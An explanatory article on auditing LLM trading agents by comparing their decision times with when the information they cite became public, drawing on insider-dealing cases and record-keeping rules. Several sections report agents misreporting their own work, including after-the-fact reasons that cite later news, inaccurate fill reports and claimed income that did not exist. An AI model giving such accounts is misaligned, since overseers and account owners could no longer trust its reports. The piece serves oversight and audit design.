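# Checking a trading agent's order times against the publication times of the information it cites

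## What the check does and why trade timing matters

A trading agent is a program built on a language model that reads information, decides on trades and submits orders through software tools. Suppose an agent buys shares in a company at 10:02 and, in its end-of-day report, cites a news story about a merger as the reason. The story was published at 10:41, 39 minutes after the purchase, so it can't have been the reason unless a clock is wrong or the agent received the story before it was published.

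This mismatch doesn't show why the agent bought. It may have traded on a leak. The company may also have filed a notice of the merger at 9:55, and the agent may have learned of it legitimately from that notice but cited the wrong source. Or the agent may have bought because the price had been rising, and found the merger story later, when it had a report to write. Even if the story had come out at 9:50, early enough for the agent to read it before buying, the agent could still have bought for some other reason. The comparison can therefore refute a stated reason (the explanation an agent gives for a trade, in its report or its visible reasoning), but a reason that passes is only a possible one.

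### Trading agents in 2026

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make it trade, developers wrap it in software that runs in a loop. The software gathers prices, the account balance, the owner's instructions and whatever news or filings it can reach, and combines them into one input. The model then outputs an action in a fixed format, such as buying a given amount of a given share, often with a few sentences of explanation. The software turns this into an order, sends it to the market, and starts again some minutes later.

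By 2026 people were trusting such programs with real money. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that their own laboratory built. The first, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users paid 4,984 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) into 3,505 accounts, and in each account an agent traded twelve memecoins, tokens whose price depends almost entirely on popularity. About every five minutes, the software prompted each agent to choose exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. Over the full run, there were 7.5 million model calls and roughly 300,000 actions on the blockchain. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit. The second system, which ran from June 2026, let users set up agents to trade perpetuals, a kind of futures contract with no expiry date. Most of those agents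 traded simulated money at live prices, but the record also includes 5,035 completed trades with real funds.

The trading took place in crypto markets, which have few merger announcements to trade ahead of, and the paper is not a study of insider dealing. Its record-keeping does carry over to shares, however. The model had to give a rationale with its action on every turn, and the laboratory logged each turn. In the second system, the laboratory could also trace a trade back to the prompt template and settings in force at that moment. The records weren't foolproof. Barton and colleagues retracted one of their own earlier findings, an apparent trading edge from a time lag in one group of contracts, because it was an artifact of timestamps.

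### Insider dealing, and why investigators look at the clock

Insider dealing, which Americans call insider trading, is roughly trading on inside information without the right to use it that way. Inside information is information that is not public and would probably move the price if it were. The term in US law is "material nonpublic information". What counts as public is a separate legal question. In a standard case, an office worker types up a merger agreement and buys the target's shares before the announcement. Whoever sells to him would have held out for a higher price if they had known about the merger.

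US cases of this sort usually rest on the breach of a duty to keep information confidential. In June 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged JianQing Li, a former analyst at an investment adviser. According to the SEC (2026), Li's job gave him access to confidential information about healthcare companies, and he allegedly traded in the securities of at least twelve of them. National Law Review's *SEC’s “Back to Basics” Enforcement Agenda Under Chairman Atkins* adds that his employer had agreed to keep the information secret and that the alleged profit was over $320,000. The allegation has three parts: the trader's access to the information, the date he traded, and the later date the news came out.

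The remaining one is the hardest to prove, because an investigator needs to establish what the trader knew when they traded. Direct evidence of that is rare, since few people write down that they are trading on secret information. (Lawyers also dispute whether having the information is enough or whether the trader must have used it.) Trade times are easier to get. Brokers and exchanges already record them, company announcements are timestamped, and an investigator can compare the two without the suspect's cooperation.

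A guide by a securities defence lawyer on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, describes how US authorities look for insider trading. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, runs an Insider Trading Detection Program that watches for suspicious trading around news such as mergers and refers cases to the SEC. An alert can be raised by a purchase shortly before an announcement, a position much larger than the trader's usual ones, or a trader's first use of short-term options. The same lawyer's earlier article on Mondaq covers ARTEMIS, an SEC system that reportedly searches billions of trades for people who repeatedly profit from trading around announcements and for accounts that trade at the same time. The SEC is still expanding these efforts, and Sher Tremonte's *Fall 2026 Update on SEC and CFTC Enforcement* (2026) lists a new Office of Artificial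 Intelligence & Analytics among its initiatives.

The lawyer is right that an alert is not proof, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are a million active accounts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of buying a particular company's shares by luck in the fortnight before a bid for it. Then about a thousand accounts will have bought early. The expected number that do so before two particular unrelated bids is one, and before five it is one billionth. (The chances aren't really independent, because some people make a living by guessing takeover targets, so the true figures fall more slowly.) A single early purchase is therefore very weak evidence about a trader, but a run of them is much stronger.

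### The Balli complaint

On 12 November 2026, the SEC filed a civil complaint against Chetram Balli, and federal prosecutors in Brooklyn brought a parallel criminal charge. Balli had worked since 1989 at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, where he was a document processing specialist. *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading* (Robert, 2026) reports that he produced legal documents and SEC filings for the firm's lawyers, and prosecutors say he traded ahead of at least five of the firm's major deals.

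Basis Desk's *SEC Charges Law Firm Worker in $55,000 Insider Case* (2026), a machine-written summary of the SEC's Litigation Release No. 26685, reports that the alleged conduct occurred on at least eight occasions between May 2025 and October 2026. It also reports that the SEC's Market Abuse Unit found the trades by analysing data from the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central record of orders in US shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each order to this record from the moment the order arises until it is filled or cancelled. Before the record existed, investigators had to piece together an order's history from the separate records of many firms.

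Much of the case against Balli is about the timing of his trades. In May 2025 he bought about 14,900 shares in the software company E2open, which he had never owned before, according to Realtid's *Han såg miljardaffärerna först*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters and the prosecutors. Just under two weeks later WiseTech Global, a Cravath client, made a cash bid at a 28% premium. Balli sold all his shares two days after the bid, for an alleged gain of $14,978. The SEC complaint describes a similar sequence for the share-trading platform Forge Global, according to Dagens PS's *Cravath-anställd åtalas för insiderhandel i klientaffärer* (2026). Balli bought 1,242 shares on 5 November 2025 at an average of $26.30 and sold them at $44.21 about a week later, after news that Charles Schwab was buying the company.

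Not every trade paid. Balli also bought Paramount Skydance shortly before it announced its $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, and made nothing on it. The prosecutors count that trade all the same, which makes sense if what they are after is the order of events. (The profit figures themselves differ: prosecutors say $71,756 for five deals, the SEC about $55,000 for eight.)

The timing of Balli's trades could still be luck, so the case also rests on his access to information. Dagens PS reports, again from the complaint, that he could see lawyers' requests in the firm's internal system even for matters he wasn't working on. All of this is allegation, and no court has ruled on it. Robert's follow-up, *Former Cravath employee considers plea deal after insider trading charges* (2026), reports that Balli was considering a plea deal by 17 November.

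### What changes when the trader is an agent

Balli never had to say why he bought E2open. Human traders who do give a reason tend to give it late and through a lawyer. In August 2026 the SEC charged Gavin Wolfe, alleging that he bought shares in a gas company on a tip from a banker friend before a buyout was announced in February 2022. Both men deny it. CNA's *SEC charges former Bank of America investment banker with insider trading* reports that Wolfe's lawyer said his client had bought on an "independent investment thesis" and that testimony and documents support this. They may, but the two sides are now arguing over what Wolfe was thinking more than four years ago.

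A trading agent can be required to write down a reason for each trade, so a reviewer can check whether the trade came before the information the agent cites. If it did, that one case is enough to refute the explanation. Surveillance of human traders looks for trades that came before an announcement, but one such trade could be chance, so investigators need to find repeated cases. Human suspects rarely give a reason that can be checked this way, because someone accused of buying ahead of an announcement would not claim to have bought because of it.

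The software can also record all of the model's inputs. In Balli's case, investigators had to infer what he knew from what he could see on the firm's system. A complete log of an agent's inputs would show what text the model had received before it placed the order, but not which part of that text led it to trade. An incomplete log could leave out text the model had received.

Barton and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt an agent's written reason for a trade. They asked agents to work out, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange would close the position by force. Agents stated this figure in 45.0% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their position sizes did not change. Leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) followed a risk setting that the user had chosen beforehand. The information agents saw did affect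 what they bought. They were shown a short table of the market's biggest movers, and an asset ranked third among the gainers, the last place displayed, attracted 1.75 times as many purchases as one ranked just below the cutoff. These results come from one platform, and choosing a position's size is different from choosing what to buy, but they suggest that a log of what an agent saw may explain its trades better than its own account does.

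Some signs that investigators look for in human trading also mean less when the traders are agents. One is many separate accounts buying the same thing at the same time, which naturally raises suspicion of a shared tip. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Terminal Pro bought the same token within one hour. All of those agents ran on the same model and watched the same twelve tokens, so they could have made the same purchase without a tip.

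### The times to compare

The check needs precise names for the moments involved. **Decision time** is the moment the agent committed to the trade, after which nothing it read could have influenced it. **Order time** is the moment the agent's software submitted the order, which is earlier than the moment the market received or filled it. **First public time** is the earliest moment at which the specific fact relied on was open to the investing public, from any source. The **margin** is then

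margin = decision time − first public time,

and a negative margin means that the agent decided before the information was public. Three invented variants of the merger example show why the definition uses these two times and not the more obvious pair, the order time and the time on the cited story. In each of them the agent cites the 10:41 story.

| | Decision time | Order time | First public time | Margin |
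|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cited story broke the news | 10:01 | 10:02 | 10:41 | −40 minutes |
| The company had filed a notice earlier | 10:01 | 10:02 | 9:55 | +6 minutes |
| The order went out late | 10:39 | 10:43 | 10:41 | −2 minutes |

In the middle row, the stated reason is still false, because the agent can't have read the 10:41 story by 10:01. But the merger was already public, so the problem is a bad citation, not inside information. In the last row, the agent placed the order two minutes after the story came out, but it had decided to trade while the merger was still secret. A check that compared only the order and publication times would pass this trade.

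**Reference time**, the period or event that a piece of data describes, is easily mistaken for publication time. A company's third-quarter results describe a quarter that ends on 30 September, but the company may not publish them until 24 October. If an agent buys on 5 October and cites those results, a database that files them under 30 September will show the purchase coming five days after the data. The purchase actually came nineteen days before publication, so the correct margin is minus nineteen days.

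## Recording when the agent read, decided and ordered

The margin depends on when the agent made its decision, but exchange and broker records begin only when an order reaches them. Everything earlier happens on machines controlled by the operator (the person or firm running the agent) or its suppliers, so a reviewer usually can't tell when the decision was made unless the operator's software recorded it.

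### One purchase, event by event

In the merger example, the agent decided at 10:01, ordered at 10:02 and later cited a story published at 10:41. The table lists the events in that purchase, with invented times to the second.

| Event | Time | Who stamps it | What the stamp helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fetches a news item | 10:00:40 | Agent's software, often also the news supplier | Whether the item was within the agent's reach |
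| Software assembles the model's input | 10:00:58 | Agent's software | Which items the agent read, and their read times |
| Model call starts | 10:01:00 | Agent's software, model provider | The latest moment at which an item could still have counted |
| Model returns its decision | 10:01:14 | Agent's software, model provider | What the agent chose to do |
| Software submits the order | 10:02:00 | Agent's software | The order time |
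| Broker and exchange receive the order | 10:02:01 | Broker, exchange | Whether the operator's order time is credible |
| Exchange fills the order | 10:02:03 | Exchange | The price and quantity |
| Agent writes its report | 16:30:00 | Agent's software | What the agent could have read before explaining itself |

Fetching an item and reading it are different events. The software may download forty headlines and pass ten to the model, and only those ten have a read time. It may also log a successful download when nothing useful arrived. In one of their model comparisons, Barton and colleagues found that 14.9% of tool calls had failed even though the connection reported success, because the error message came back inside a normal reply. The log therefore has to hold the exact text the model received.

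The operator could later alter the timestamps from its own software, but not those from the broker or the exchange. These outside timestamps set a latest possible time for the decision, since the agent must have decided before its order arrived, but they don't show how much earlier it decided. If the operator rents its model from a provider, the provider's log is an outside record of the decision itself. An operator that runs the model on its own hardware has no outside record of the decision.

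### The last model call

In an ordinary call, a language model works only from the input it receives at the start. If a call runs from 10:01:00 to 10:01:14, news that breaks at 10:01:05 can't affect the answer. A reviewer can't tell from the log exactly when during the call the agent committed to the trade, but can use the start of the call as the decision time, because nothing that arrived later could have influenced the decision. The gap between the start of the call and the actual decision is usually small. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ten models trading with simulated money, recorded median call lengths between 2.3 and 21.5 seconds, depending on the model.

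Some providers let the model search the web during a call. Such calls are an exception because the results enter the model's input after the call has started. The operator then needs the provider's record of each result and when it arrived. Without that record, the only safe limit on when the model read a result is the end of the call.

Many agents also make several calls before ordering. For example, the agent requests a price, the software looks it up, and a new call begins with the price added to the input. In Barton and colleagues' second system, each agent had ten such tools and had to use one of them to end its turn. The decision time is the start of the last call that could have changed or stopped the trade. In the table, 46 seconds pass between the decision and the order. If ordinary code spent that time checking the order against a fixed size limit, the decision time stays at 10:01:00.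 If a second model reviewed the order in a call that started at 10:01:40, and could have rejected it, the decision time moves to 10:01:40.

This rule favours the agent. Suppose the trading model chose to buy at 10:39, the merger story came out at 10:41, and a second model approved the order at 10:42. The rule gives a margin of plus one minute, although the trading model chose to buy two minutes before the news. A model that can only approve or reject orders can't have proposed the trade, so a reviewer should also note when the call that first proposed it began.

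### Orders that outlast the decision

A limit order to buy, which fills only at a given price or lower, can stay open for hours. Suppose the agent places one at 9:30 and it doesn't fill until 11:00. Anyone who compares the fill time with the 10:41 story will conclude that the agent bought nineteen minutes after the news, when it had chosen to buy more than an hour before the story came out. The margin should therefore never include the fill time.

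The agent may also wake at 10:45, find the story in its input next to its open order, and leave the order alone. The story could well be why the agent didn't cancel the order but can't be why it placed it, so the choice at 10:45 needs its own decision time and stated reason.

Large orders cause the same confusion on a bigger scale. Institutions rarely buy a large position all at once, because doing so would push up the price. An agent might decide at 10:01 to buy 100,000 shares and hand the order to an execution algorithm, a conventional program that feeds it to the market in small pieces from 10:02 until 16:00. At an even pace, the algorithm will have bought about 11% of the shares when the story comes out at 10:41, and the other 89% will have times after the news. Every piece still results from the 10:01 decision, unless a model chose the pieces as the day went on. If the record doesn't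 link the pieces to the original order, a reviewer who samples them at random will mostly find purchases that look innocent because they came after the news.

An amended order reflects two decisions. If the agent raises its limit price at 10:45, the story may explain the higher price, but the agent had already decided to buy when it placed the original order. Brokers often handle such a change as a cancellation followed by a new order with a new identifier. FIX, the message format that most brokers use, has a field for the earlier order's identifier, and the agent's log should record that identifier too.

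Agents can also set triggers that act when the price reaches some level. If a trigger sends an order by itself, the decision time is that of the call that set the trigger, but if it only wakes the agent, the agent makes a new decision with its own time. The log should show that the trigger existed. In one 48-hour window, 24 of the 35 positions opened by Barton and colleagues' agents lacked the protective trigger they should have had, because the software had hit a quota.

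### Several agents, and memory

In some trading systems, an analyst agent reads the news, a trader agent chooses the order, and a risk agent approves it. If the analyst reads a leaked draft at 9:50 and passes on only the words "strong buy", nothing in the trader's input will look suspicious. Each message between agents therefore needs a list of the items and earlier messages that went into it, so that a reviewer can trace a decision back to the items the agents read. For this check, an item's read time is the earliest time any agent received it.

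Memory creates a similar gap inside a single agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software has it condense old material into notes, which replace the originals in later inputs. Suppose the agent reads about a merger on Monday, the company announces it on Wednesday, and the agent rewrites its notes on Thursday and then buys. If the log dates the notes by their last rewrite, the agent appears to have learned of the merger a day after the announcement, when it knew two days before the announcement.

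Rewrites of this kind are routine. Barton and colleagues counted 77,269 memory operations, of which 66% were compactions, which are rewrites meant to shorten the notes, although 40% of the compactions made the file longer. They also found an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text its owner had deleted and was still citing that text three weeks later.

Historical tests can produce the opposite error. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a summary written after a trade can carry later information back into a simulated decision, even when the events it describes happened before the trade. To address both errors, each note should keep the identifiers and read times of its sources, and the software should save each rewrite as a new version and keep the old one.

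### Reasons written after the trade

The 16:30 report comes from a new model call, which has no access to the computation that produced the purchase. It uses only the text the software supplies, which by then may include the fill, the day's price movements and the 10:41 story. A model that has to explain the purchase from this material will probably mention the merger, even without any intent to deceive, because the merger is the best explanation in the text.

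Tian and colleagues' audit gives some idea of how reliable such reports are. It covers 7,609 account-rounds, each a single turn of one account. Of these, 7,299 were for accounts trading six cryptocurrencies between 30 September and 7 October 2026, and 310 were for accounts trading US shares and funds on 28 and 29 September. The accounts traded simulated money at real prices. In each round, the model received market data and its own holdings, and returned a reason along with a list of orders, which could be empty. The software filled or rejected the orders. In a second call, the model received the receipt and had to report what had happened. The audit kept the input, decision, orders, receipt, account before and after, and report as separate items so that it could compare them.

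The software's cash and holdings records matched the recorded fills in every round, but the models' reports were less reliable. In the crypto rounds, 97.35% of decisions followed the required format, while only 90.81% of reports were accurate, even though the models only had to copy figures from the receipt they had just received. DeepSeek V3.2's reports were accurate only 14.33% of the time, although 98.73% of its decisions were valid. One of its reports included both a statement that no orders had gone out and a count of two filled orders.

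Of the 668 failed reports, 395 failed because bad formatting kept the software from parsing them. Of the reports it could parse, 96.05% were right, and eight of the ten models were accurate at least 99.7% of the time. The audit used only mechanical checks on numbers and format, so it didn't test whether the stated reasons were true. It shows that a model can trade properly and then misdescribe what it did, but not that reports are usually wrong. Barton and colleagues' agents similarly claimed income from funding payments (periodic payments between holders of perpetuals) on a platform that paid none. The team now judges experiments by the reconstructed fills and ignores the agents' own accounts.

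Along with a decision, a model in the audit could make numerical promises about its portfolio after the trade, such as keeping a fifth of it in cash. The crypto agents kept 94.36% of their promises overall but only 62.63% in rounds where they proposed an order, mostly because a risk control blocked the orders in 87 of those 219 rounds and left the portfolio unchanged. In the blocked rounds, only 37 of 131 promises held, compared with 139 of 150, or about 93%, in the remaining rounds. Someone who compared the promises with the final holdings without looking at the order and its rejection would blame the models for failures that the risk control mostly caused.

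A reason written in the same call as the order is better evidence than a report written that evening, because the model can't have read news published after the order. The stated reason may still not be the real one. Models write from beginning to end, so if the required format puts the order before the reason, the written reason can't have influenced the order.

### Fixing the reason before the order goes out

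The first remedy is to save the agent's reason for each order before the order is sent. The program that sends orders to the broker should reject any order that lacks a saved record of the model's full input, its stated reason, the sources it cites, the proposed order and the model version. Barton and colleagues plan a similar ledger that also records the market data the agent received for every order.

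An outsider has little reason to trust such a record yet, because the operator could rewrite it in the evening. So the next step is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. The common method SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If the operator publishes the hash or deposits it with someone else at 10:01:20, it can reveal the text months later, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that the text is the same. Meanwhile the reason stays private, which matters to traders who don't want to announce a purchase before making it. (The operator should add a long random string to the text first. Otherwise an outsider could hash every likely order, such as "buy 500 shares", until one matched.)

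The deposit also needs a date that the operator can't choose. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets out how to get one:

1. The operator sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, an independent service with its own clock.
2. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the signed result, known as a token.
3. The operator's software stores the token and only then releases the order.
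4. A reviewer later recomputes the hash from the text and checks the authority's signature.

The timestamping authority never receives the text of the reason. A token from 10:01:20 shows that the reason existed by then, which is before the exchange received the order and well before the 10:41 story. The token doesn't show how much earlier the reason was written, so the operator could have written it days before. Clock error also makes comparisons of a few seconds less reliable.

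Tokens for single records don't stop the operator from throwing away an awkward record together with its token. An append-only log, to which the software can add entries but from which nobody can remove them unnoticed, deals with this by linking the entries:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, followed by the text of entry *n*).

If someone edits or deletes entry 40, the hashes of entry 41 and everything after it no longer match. The operator could recompute the whole chain, so it also has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals. Each deposit fixes every entry up to that point. Tian and colleagues' audit lacked this step. Every indexed file from their crypto rounds matched its stored SHA-256 hash, but they held both the files and the hashes, and they say this is "not external notarization".

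A log is much more useful if a reviewer can replay it, rebuilding each input from the stored items and following the account from one trade to the next. Replaying a log can expose simple mistakes. One crypto record in the audit was numbered round 84, but its timestamp and the original request placed it at round 14. When Tian and colleagues sorted the records by time, the account's cash and holdings were again consistent from one record to the next.

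Running the model again is an unreliable way to check the log, because models choose their words partly at random. Barton and colleagues gave models the same recorded market situations three times each and required them to trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of the cases, and the two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. A different trade on a rerun is therefore not evidence of tampering, so the log has to contain the original output.

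Replaying historical decisions can also let later information slip into the input. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding this. Two runs with the same information up to a given moment must make the same decision at that moment, whatever information comes later. Changing the later data and checking for a different decision tests this condition, but finds only the leaks that the test happens to trigger. Fonseca planted 33 leaks in trial programs, and a detector that compared pairs of runs missed 18 of them.

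### What a sealed log can leave out

Hashes and timestamps protect whatever the operator put into the log, including mistakes, but they can't show that the log is complete. An operator could give the agent a leaked document through a channel the software doesn't record, or have a second agent read the leak elsewhere and pass on the name of a share. The operator could also deposit ten reasons before a trade and reveal only the one that turns out to fit. A single numbered chain makes this last trick harder, because the other nine entries remain in it and a reviewer can ask to see them.

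The best defence is to count the log's entries against records that other people hold. Every order on the broker's list and every model call on the provider's bill should have an entry in the log. In Tian and colleagues' crypto data, for example, 7,299 rounds with two calls each should have produced 14,598 calls, but the table of calls has 14,833 entries. Tian and colleagues attribute the extra 235 to a wider set of attempts and recovery records, and say that these aren't additional successful decisions. They are probably right, but 840 supporting logs of attempts were missing, so nobody can fully reconstruct what happened outside the completed rounds. An investigation of a suspected leak would examine the unmatched calls first.

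### What researchers document

Commercial operators rarely publish their logs, but academic papers on trading agents give some idea of ordinary practice. Xu and colleagues' review, from November 2026, covers 18 of them, most of which test an agent on past data. To count as fully documented on timing, a paper had to explain when each type of input became available and set out the steps from the agent's signal to the executed trade. The criterion applied to 14 papers (the other four were market simulators or framework proposals). Each of the 14 documented only part of this.

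The paper on MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, comes fairly close to documenting its timing fully. Company accounts enter the system as quarterly reports become available, and signals from the end of one month are evaluated over the next. But the system also chooses which firms to compare using descriptions of companies and sectors, and the paper doesn't specify when those descriptions were available. A more basic mistake, which the review warns against, is to compute a signal from the day's closing price and then assume a purchase at that same close.

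*Agentic Trading*, the larger survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), found that 47 of 80 tested systems reported how their orders were executed. These counts cover only what was reported, so a poorly documented system may still have handled time correctly. Xu and colleagues also chose their 18 papers by hand, so their counts can't be generalized to the whole field. They recommend keeping timestamps traced to their origin, tool responses, changes to memory, signals and executions. A reviewer of a live agent needs almost exactly these records, but most researchers who were free to publish them haven't done so.

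### What firms must record

Regulated firms already have to keep detailed records of orders. In the US, SEC Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to keep a memorandum of each customer order, including its terms and when they received and entered the order. Rule 17a-4 governs how they store their records. Since 2022, it has allowed either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original record after any change. Either option resembles an append-only log, but the rule doesn't require an independent timestamp on each entry.

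In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/565 requires an investment firm to record its own initial decisions to deal as well as its clients' orders, with the exact time of the decision and an identifier for the trader or algorithm responsible. The UK kept the same requirements in its own law when it left the EU. These rules don't require the firm to keep a copy of everything the algorithm read before the decision.

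US regulators have so far offered suggestions specific to AI agents. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, reminds brokers that the existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. It also says that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, and tracking which model version was used and when. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, the FINRA executive Greg Ruppert listed trade execution agents among the types that firms were beginning to explore, and added that the post created no new requirements.

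It isn't settled whether a broker must keep prompts as records. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) explains that firms have historically not had to treat internet searches as records, while Rule 17a-4 does cover internal communications. A trading agent's activity resembles both, since fetching a news story is something like a search and a message from an analyst agent to a trader agent is much like an internal communication. Duane Morris advises routing business use through approved platforms that keep logs. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further and recommends logging every intermediate tool call and data fetch and keeping the logs under Rule 17a-4. Those logs would cover most of what a timing review needs, but this is a law firm's advice, and FINRA's own text doesn't require it.

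SEC examiners may start asking for such logs anyway. National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* reports that the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2027, released on 23 October 2026, include how firms monitor the AI they use in trading. These priorities and the record-keeping rules apply to regulated firms, so an individual whose agent trades only their own money generally has no duty under them to record what the agent read.

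## When information became public

The records described so far can establish the decision time, but calculating the margin also requires the first public time, which the operator's log doesn't contain. A reviewer has to get it from whoever published the fact behind the trade, and usually finds several possible times. A company's results may have one timestamp on the press release, another on the regulator's website and a third from a news service. Choosing between them is partly a legal question, because courts and regulators disagree about what "public" means.

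### Texas Gulf Sulphur

A court could treat information as public once somebody releases it, once it has spread widely, or once investors have had time to absorb it. Each view had a supporter in the best-known US case.

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario. Its experts had never seen a first hole so rich in copper and zinc. The company kept the result secret while it bought the surrounding land. By April 1964 rumours had reached the New York papers, so the company issued a statement that called the drilling inconclusive and promised a definite announcement, which it made on 16 April. Francis Coates, a director, attended the press conference, then telephoned his son-in-law, a broker, and ordered 2,000 shares for family trusts.

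The clock times below come from the appeal decision, the Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968).

| Time on 16 April 1964 | Event | Coates's margin if the news became public then |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | Ontario's Minister of Mines gives Canadian media a short statement | +40 minutes |
| 10:00 | The company starts reading its announcement to US financial reporters | +20 minutes |
| 10:10 or 10:15 | The reading ends | +10 or +5 minutes |
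| Shortly before 10:20 | Coates orders the shares | |
| 10:29 | Merrill Lynch's private wire carries the news | −9 minutes |
| 10:54 | The Dow Jones ticker tape carries the news | −34 minutes |

The margins use 10:20 as the decision time because Coates ordered at roughly that time. He may have decided earlier. His lawyers' *Trial Memorandum for Defendant Coates* (1966) concedes that he had seen a rough draft of the announcement the previous afternoon. If he made up his mind then, every margin in the table is negative.

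The trial judge cleared Coates because the company had already made its announcement when he called. The *Trial Memorandum for Defendant Coates* quotes the SEC's position that insiders must wait until investors have had a reasonable time to evaluate the news, and points out that the SEC had not yet said how long that was. The Second Circuit called the reading of the announcement "merely the first step in the process of dissemination" and held that Coates should at least have waited until he could reasonably expect the news on the Dow Jones tape. The court did not decide whether insiders must then wait longer while investors absorb the news.

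The threshold wasn't exactly 10:54, since the tape ran later than expected that morning. The Canadian reports didn't help Coates either, because the company had promised an official announcement and the judges held that its insiders had to wait for that announcement to spread.

The waiting rule applies to insiders. An investor with no duty to the company could buy as soon as they heard the news. So the release is usually the relevant time for an agent that trades for an ordinary fund, but an agent that trades for a company director would need to wait for the wider distribution.

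### Later tests in the US and Europe

Bondi and Wheatley (2023), in *The Law of Insider Trading*, find two competing tests in later US decisions. The SEC prefers the one that follows Texas Gulf Sulphur. Under this test, information counts as public once it has become available to investors generally. Under the other, it counts as public once trading has fully worked it into the share price, even if only a few people know it, because nobody can profit from it any more.

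The price test makes economic sense, but it is very hard to apply because nobody can observe the moment when a price fully reflects a fact. Under this test, a leak could also become public through the trades of the people who received it. The availability test is easier to use, but it sets no fixed waiting period. Courts have accepted waits from fifteen minutes to several days.

A company's website can count as a public source. Regulation FD, the SEC's 2000 rule against telling selected investors first, requires distribution to be broad and open to everyone. Bondi and Wheatley interpret this as excluding pages behind a subscription. Under guidance from 2008, whether a website counts also depends on whether the company has told investors to look there. The SEC investigated Netflix after its chief executive announced a viewing record on his personal Facebook page, but took no enforcement action.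 It used the case to explain that the same rule covers social media.

Publishing part of a story doesn't make the rest public. In *United States v. Mylett*, newspapers had already reported rumours of an acquisition when an insider privately confirmed them and named the target. A divided appeals court upheld the conviction of the man who traded, because the insider's information was substantially more specific than the newspapers'. A trading agent's order time should therefore be checked against the time when the particular fact in its stated reason first became public. If the press reported at 9:30 that a company was looking for a buyer and at 10:41 that it had accepted $40 a share, the order time of an agent that cites the $40 price should be checked against 10:41.

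The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as, among other things, information that has not been made public, and sets no waiting period after publication. It requires companies to publish inside information in a way that gives the public fast access and lets them assess it completely, correctly and in time. An implementing regulation from 2016 adds that the information must go to as wide a public as possible, free of charge and at the same time across the EU. A press conference for invited reporters would not meet that standard. Section 58 of Britain's Criminal Justice Act 1993 is more lenient, in that information may count as public even if people can get it only through diligence or expertise, or by paying a fee.

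A reviewer can use the timing check without resolving these disputes by recording the earliest and latest times at which the information could reasonably be said to have become public. For the Timmins discovery, these would be 9:40 and 10:54. If the agent decided before the earliest time, the trade is early whichever time is used. If it decided between the two, the reviewer should report both margins and the legal test behind each. Decisions between the two times will probably be common, because software that checks a source every minute will often act before a news service has written anything.

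### Acceptance, posting and the first news report

Most US company news eventually reaches EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. Each filing has an acceptance time, when the system takes in the document, and a posting time, when it appears on the website. The first media report usually comes after both.

Jonathan Rogers, Douglas Skinner and Sarah Zechman measured these steps for 16,657 filings, made between March 2012 and December 2013, in which executives and directors disclosed trades in their own companies' shares. According to Chicago Booth, where Skinner teaches, EDGAR accepted a filing within seconds and posted it 30 to 40 seconds later. The first media report typically followed 20 to 30 seconds after that, or about a minute after acceptance, though sometimes the delay was much longer.

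Prices moved when a filing was posted and moved again when Dow Jones reported it, even though the report only repeated the facts in the filing. If investors had fully absorbed the filing when it was posted, the report should have had no effect. So investors don't fully absorb even a short form with a few numbers on it as soon as it is available.

The acceptance time is often the easiest of the three to find, but it is slightly earlier than the time the document becomes public. A check that relies on it will pass an agent that got the document between acceptance and posting. For years, some investors got filings in that interval.

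### The subscriber head start

An SEC contractor ran a feed called the Public Dissemination Service, which delivered filings directly to about forty subscribers for roughly $15,000 a year. The SEC sent each filing to this feed, to its own file server and to the EDGAR website. All three should have received it at the same time, but the website often received it a few seconds to several minutes late. Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts, researchers at Columbia, subscribed to the feed and wrote software to record when each filing arrived at each place. The *Wall Street Journal* used their data to make the problem public in October 2014.

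Bolandnazar, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Against the Random Expiration of Private Information*, found no evidence that the SEC or its contractor had meant to favour anyone. The feed and the website hadn't been coordinated properly. The delays were close to random. Only the time of day explained much of the variation, with the longest delays around 4 pm, when the market closes and filings pile up.

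Economists can rarely observe when traders receive private information or what it contains, except in the court records of insider dealing cases. This accident gave them the full text, the time the early recipients got it and the time everyone else did. Because neither companies nor traders controlled the length of the delay, the researchers could compare long and short delays much as they would in an experiment.

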